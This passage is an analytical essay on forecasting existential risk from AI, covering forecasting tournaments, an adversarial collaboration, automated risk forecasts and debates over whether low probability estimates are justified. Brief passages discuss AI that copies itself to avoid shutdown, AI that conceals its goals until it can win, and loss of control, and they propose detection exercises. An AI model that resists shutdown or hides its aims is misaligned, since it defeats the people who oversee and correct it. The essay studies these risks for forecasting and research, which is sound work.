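The best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament in which participants gave written reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor found speculative. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, had 169 people forecast threats to humanity in several stages. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. Participants exchanged arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for those who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

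The median AI expert gave a 3% probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individuals differed much more than the medians did. According to a reader's comparison in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and their highest was 10%.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others.

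Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general, and evidence about AI alone might not change their views on that.

Some of the starting figures may not reflect considered views. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the answer format affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had measured the size of that difference.

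The format may also have made agreement harder. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants later complained of slow comment threads, hasty notes and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten their own reasoning. If poor discussion was the problem, a smaller and more intensive exercise should have produced more agreement.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

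The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven AI experts who were worried. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had moved them.

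Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. Their starting points look like the competing reference classes offered in reference-class tennis. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

The two groups then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds most. One of the best would close the gap by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or 5%, on average across its possible answers. A question would also score 5% if it had a 1 in 20 chance of ending the whole disagreement and otherwise had no effect. A low score shows that the participants didn't expect to agree by 2030, but it doesn't rule out an event that would bring them together.

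The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly power would shift after AI surpasses people at such work, and there may be little evidence on that before then.

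### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each group's probabilities with what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
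| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The true ratio is probably much lower, because the results aren't independent and faster progress in general would raise all four. This evidence should still shift people's views. The pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the following period superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less.

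But a ratio that favours fast progress does not necessarily favour catastrophe. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Across all topics, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more hopeful about climate technology.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This favors the outside view, but many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, the easiest cases for such rules.

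### Forecasts of smaller disasters

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Harford saw promise in this project under a slightly different name. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it takes the median forecast of four leading AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model does its own web search and gives reasons, and the forecasts run weekly, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

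In its headline question, a catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, rather than extinction or loss of control. A separate question covers AI-enabled human disempowerment. The last column comes from a panel of human experts who answered a similar question in May and June.

| By the end of | AI models: caused by AI | AI models: any cause | Human experts: caused by AI |
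|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 5% |

(Harford gives a figure below 5% for AI by 2050. The weekly updates may account for the difference.)

The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, even though all four could search the same web. Agreement wouldn't mean much by itself, because the models have learned from much the same human writing.

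The more useful part of the project is its checkable forecasts of lesser harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. These cover human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI acts against its users' intentions. The project also includes estimates of how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimate was 1.42 times the usual figure. Alexander gives a reason to be cautious about this result, which is that about a year earlier the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

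Lesser harms can separate the theories only if the two sides expect different numbers of them, and the human panel's forecasts suggest they may not. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Either outcome would only weakly distinguish the two forecasts, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89 if the event happened and 1.27 if it didn't. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants also mostly agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. These results support the February post on this point.

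Experts do disagree with each other, however. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk up to late 2030. For 18 kinds, the average probability of a disaster was at least 10% if nobody took extra precautions, where a disaster meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 85% or more. They overlap, so the chance is lower, but it is still at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The other panel gave no more than a one in four chance by 2031 of an event with the same financial threshold and a threshold of only 50 deaths. By 2031 we should have some idea which group was closer, although Saeri and colleagues also counted harms that are harder to verify, such as damage to democracy.

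### Observations that would separate the theories

The 2023 participants helped find better tests. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult.

The speed of AI progress is easy to observe, and people already agree that faster progress means more risk. In the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists both said that it leaves less time to adapt. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of people by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Rapid progress would therefore raise the estimate, but it can't show whether people would keep control of AI.

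A test of dangerous behaviour comes closer to that question. One of the strongest questions from 2023 was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would shift their views where theoretical arguments hadn't, and the worried group said that years without such a finding would reassure them, which is the advance agreement the post calls for. Suppose the finding has a 70% chance if the fearful theory is true and a 20% chance if the hopeful theory is true. If such a group reports the finding, Ben's probability rises from 4% to 13% and Anna's from 0.03% to 0.1%. If none does, Ben's falls to 1.5% and Anna's to 0.01%. Anna would need about seven independent findings of this strength to reach even odds.

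Evidence about society's response would settle disputes like the one over the exploits. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models were already public, so the directive didn't count as restricting a first release, but the forecaster who expected governments to act could still cite it as evidence.

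Nobody can safely test whether an AI could kill everyone, though new lethal technologies were among what would most worry the sceptics. An AI that hides its aims until it can win is also hard to detect from its ordinary behaviour. Researchers could instead train a model to conceal a goal and ask a second team to find it. Concealment would look less threatening if these teams kept succeeding as models became more capable. If they began to fail, measurements of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety.

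These tests work only if people commit to forecasts beforehand. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that data can discredit an honestly reported opinion even where the two sides would never agree. If experts shape their forecasts to survive the test, data can discredit them only where it would also produce agreement. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 informative questions about AI risk, on which both sides can commit to forecasts. The 2022 tournament's next group of questions falls due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts nine to one on when such AI arrives.

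## Whether the objection counts equally against confidence in safety

People who reject every probability estimate for an AI catastrophe still have to decide how worried to be, and many end up not very worried. Their opponents reply that if no reference class supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, none supports a 0.1% chance either, so not knowing the probability is no reason to treat it as low.

Aryeh Englander made this charge in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Englander accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and that there are no really good reference classes. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Englander asked how they could be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor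 wanted governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

### Cowen's agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw what the printing press would do, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also thinks that people who reason about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to picture than a complicated world that works.

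Cowen doesn't claim that AI is safe. He supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that we can't stay on the ground. He thinks the unusually calm period that most living Americans have known is ending, so we will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI at least offers large benefits.

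*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023) accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay by testing three readings of it on an imaginary case in which astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

- Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever kill humanity. But we have no base rate for alien starships, and few people would relax for that reason.
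- Perhaps he means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Someone could list ninety-nine other reasons for the aliens' visit, such as buying uranium or seeking converts, but this wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the outcomes aren't equally likely.
- Perhaps he means that we should treat an unproven danger as zero. Alexander says doctors made this mistake with the new coronavirus, when they took the lack of studies on whether it spread between people as a reason not to worry.

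Alexander's criticism is fair to the passage about distant possibilities, but less fair to Cowen's answer about the plane, which concerns the alternatives to AI and not the size of the risk. In that answer, Cowen predicts that countries won't agree to slow down and that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Someone who is radically agnostic about the effects of AI has no grounds for the second prediction.

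Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, would work on airline safety before boarding an unreliable plane. He also argues in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* that broad predictions can succeed where detailed ones fail. Someone who watched early humans master fire could not have predicted the steam engine, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals.

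Ignorance by itself doesn't support a low probability or a high one, so Mowshowitz goes too far in the other direction when he claims that true agnosticism favours danger. He reasons that most possible arrangements of matter contain little that we value, but this repeats the mistake of counting the aliens' possible motives, since nobody has shown that the arrangements are equally likely.

### Whether forecasts are too high

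Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why estimates of the risk "may be systematically inflated". People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Within the AI safety community, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasting may also attract people who already worry about extinction.

We can sometimes know that an estimate of catastrophe is too high without knowing the right figure, just as we know that meat weighs less than the reading when a shopkeeper has a thumb on the scale. But the meat does have a weight, so someone who uses this argument has to accept that some lower probability would be more accurate. They would also need to know that nothing is making estimates too low. Companies that sell AI have an interest in reassuring people, and Gowers avoided the whole subject for fear of reaching a high figure.

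Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, which makes sense when the question is whether to accept a particular restriction. But this doesn't show that the forecasts are too high overall, and elsewhere in the essay they say we can't know whether they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor occasionally hint at a benchmark. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. That figure suggests what they consider normal, though it isn't their estimate of the risk.

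Another of their reasons concerns the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event no chance at all receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so they think that someone with a range of estimates should report the higher end. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the true chance q of an event is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 1%. If the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

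$$E[\,q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)\,]=\bar q\ln p+(1-\bar q)\ln(1-p)$$

where q̄ is the average of the three chances. The best report is p = q̄, or about 0.34%.

The average is 34 times the middle value of one in 10,000, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a note that a middle value might better match what we mean by a true belief. But if the forecaster's uncertainty is accurate, about 0.34% of such events will happen, which is 34 times as many as someone who always reported the middle value would predict. The score therefore rewards reporting the average, even when it looks alarmingly high next to the middle value.

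### Whether restrictions would raise the risk

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman asks "by how much?" in response to the claim that restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they don't need a number, just as we can tell that cutting a car's brake cables makes it more dangerous without knowing how often cars crash.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that if governments allow only a few organisations to have powerful AI, many products will rely on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in all of those that use it. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in a similar way in the 2000s. The paper also argues that only the staff of those few organisations could then do safety research that needs deep access to the models, and that a single leak could defeat the restriction.

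Unlike cutting brake cables, however, restrictions could also make AI safer in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that limiting access might help to contain a superhuman AI. Suppose that restrictions halve the chance L of a catastrophe from losing control of AI, but double the chance M of one from people misusing it. When both chances are small, the total risk rises only if

$$M>\frac{L}{2}$$

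The restrictions lower the total from about 5% to 4% if L is 4% and M is 1%, but raise it to about 8.5% if L is 1% and M is 4%. So to say that restrictions would probably raise the risk, we need at least a rough idea of how L compares with M, and Narayanan and Kapoor think neither can be estimated. In 2025 they also wrote that the consequences of policies, including doing nothing, are uncertain in direction as well as size.

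Their more recent essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), relies more on past cases. The American government once restricted encryption because criminals might use it, then backed down, and online banking came to depend on it. For years, free tools have searched software for flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made good use of them.

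These are reasonable comparisons for misuse, the essay's main subject, because AI will also give attackers and defenders the same tool. They are much less informative about loss of control, since encryption never resisted the people who used it. Narayanan and Kapoor draw only qualitative lessons from the cases, which they have always accepted as legitimate, but Ben could draw qualitative lessons from mammoths too.

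### Whether failed predictions of doom show that this one will fail

Shendruk's examples of failed religious prophecies belong to a popular reference class, predictions of doom. Anyone who rejects every reference class for AI has to reject this one too.

Even if we accept the reference class, a history of false prophecies is only a reason to give little weight to the mere fact that someone is predicting doom, because it shows that people predict doom whether or not it is coming. It isn't evidence of safety. A smoke alarm that goes off every night is useless, but the house is no safer than it would be without an alarm. We are left with whatever probability the rest of our evidence supports.

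The record would be more informative if earlier predictions had used the same arguments as the present one. People can point to warnings about past AI models that turned out to be harmless, but the risk can rise from one model to the next. Suppose a bridge will collapse under some load of up to 100 tonnes, and every load in that range is equally likely to be the limit. The chance that it collapses under a ten-tonne lorry is 10%. If drivers keep adding ten tonnes and the bridge survives 80, the chance that it collapses by 90 is 50%. An engineer who gave a warning at each step would have raised eight false alarms by then, but the ninth warning would still deserve more attention than the first.

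Some warnings also come true, if we include disasters that leave survivors. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes a column by Cowen from 3 March 2020. The reply is by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress. In the column, Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus, and "base-raters", who thought the very bad scenarios unlikely "even if they cannot exactly say why". He wasn't sure which side was right, but he was growing more concerned.

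The group admits that it could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It objects to people who are very uncertain about a danger but act as if they were certain of safety. It doesn't claim that scares usually come true, and its objection holds however many come to nothing.

A believer in AI risk can also choose a different list of failed predictions. Alexander reminds Pinker that he doubted AI would get much more intelligent in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that it did so each time. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just below human ability. If a run of failures discredits the next prediction of doom, it should discredit the next prediction of a plateau as well. (Neither list shows whether people could control an AI that surpassed them.)

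### The case for treating danger and safety differently

There is still a reasonable case for starting with the assumption of safety. Most disasters people can imagine never happen, so a newly imagined one probably won't either. *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's story about a guard at a pillow shop who hears noises, checks for robbers and always finds that it was the wind. If he hears one noise a night and robbers come once in fifteen years, he could blame the wind every time and be right on 99.98% of nights.

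Presuming that an imagined disaster won't happen relies on a base rate, because most imaginable disasters don't happen. A night guard reasons the same way when he assumes a noise is harmless. This is a sensible starting point when we know nothing else about the disaster, but the guard should stop relying on it if he hears breaking glass. People who worry about AI think they have comparable evidence of danger. To decide whether they do, we have to look at the evidence about AI, as we would with any other base rate.

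*Red teaming existential risk from AI* applies this approach in its most extreme form. It notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and recommends that any estimate of the threat from technology start there. But prior odds of zero remain zero when multiplied by a likelihood ratio, so a forecaster who started there could never raise the estimate, however strong the evidence.

Another argument for asymmetry is that specific hypotheses should start with low probabilities, because each added detail is one more thing that has to be true. This does count against detailed stories. A forecaster should give very little credence to Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario, in which an AI turns our bodies into paperclips.

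An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, so it could be likely even if each way is unlikely. A twenty-year-old is unlikely to die of a stroke at eighty-three, or of any other particular cause at a particular age, but will certainly die. If superhuman AI could turn out in a hundred equally likely ways and thirty were catastrophic, each would have only a 1% chance, but the chance of catastrophe would be 30%.

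Anyone who expects humanity to survive after someone builds superhuman AI also has to explain how. In one scenario that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity because people succeed in giving it human values. That is a specific hypothesis too, and they think it faces serious difficulties. A defender of safety can add other scenarios, or a catch-all for those nobody has thought of, but then has to say how likely the catch-all is.

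The argument does work for the kind of safety that comes from nobody building superhuman AI. In that case, superhuman AI can't cause a catastrophe, and nothing else has to go right. The catastrophe hypothesis therefore needs an extra assumption, that someone builds it. This asymmetry has become less important as AI has improved, and it disappears once we assume that someone builds superhuman AI.

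Both arguments may reflect a more general preference for caution in reasoning. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes researchers who distrust strong conclusions from abstract theory unless they have directly relevant data. This habit is reasonable, but it also applies to abstract arguments for safety. Nor are data always a reason for calm. In March 2020 the growthers also had data, but they looked at the trend while the base-raters looked at what was normal.

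### Who has to prove what

The best argument for asymmetry is about government, not probability. Narayanan and Kapoor already held that a state must justify restricting people, and their 2026 essay says the justification should be stronger if a measure responds to predicted harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen similarly argues that worried people are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

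One reply is that permitting a risk needs a justification too. Governments require a manufacturer to show that a new type of plane is safe before airlines can fly it, because a mistake would harm passengers and people on the ground. If the state shouldn't restrict a company because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, perhaps it also shouldn't let a company endanger everyone because of such a belief, namely that the danger is negligible.

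*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that we will, within a decade, develop technology we can't be confident of surviving. The 1% refers to the arrival of the technology, which is easier to forecast than the catastrophe. Given that chance, the burden falls roughly on people who are confident of survival to explain why.

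Anyone could use a blanket rule of this kind to block anything by describing a bad enough disaster, which is also the objection to Price's limit. Regulators ask for proof about planes because planes have crashed, whereas nobody has lost control of a superhuman AI. Both burdens may therefore be real, and the weight of each should depend on what people would have to give up for the measure and whether they could undo a mistake.

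A burden of proof determines what people may do when the evidence is inconclusive, not how likely something is. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence hasn't found that he is innocent, and a bank may still decline to hire him. In an interview that the Book Haven blog quotes, Cowen says he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, but someone can say that truthfully without being convinced that it won't.

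### What is left of each denial

If the objection is that no probability of AI catastrophe exists, it counts equally against confidence in safety. A probability that doesn't exist can't be low, forecasters can't overestimate it, and restrictions can't raise it. Someone who holds this view can still oppose restrictions as expensive or unjust, but not on the grounds that catastrophe is unlikely.

The objection also counts against people who say that no figure is justified and then rely on a low one. We would need 44 safe cases to rule out a 10% rate of catastrophe with 99% confidence by counting alone, and about 4,600 to rule out a rate of 0.1%. We have no cases of superhuman AI, safe or catastrophic, so counting can't support either confidence in safety or Hubinger's figure of over 10%. A critic who uses another kind of evidence to argue that the risk is low must let worried people use the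 same kind to argue that it is high.

The claim that no figure is a legitimate basis for coercive policy is easier to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently say that a disputed 10% estimate doesn't justify a ban without taking a position on how safe AI is. But they apply the same scrutiny to low estimates only if someone uses them to argue for restrictions, and a policy can rely on a low estimate without restricting anyone. If a government exempted AI companies from liability for harm because it thought serious harm unlikely, the victims would be entitled to ask for its evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* suggests asking of any AI proposal which reference classes it relies on, even implicitly, and whether evidence will arrive in time to change course.

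Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice has trouble with the second question. In 2025 they asked policymakers to prefer measures that would at least do no harm if their assumptions proved wrong. They also recommended cautiously promoting open releases of AI models, which they admit could make a superhuman AI harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
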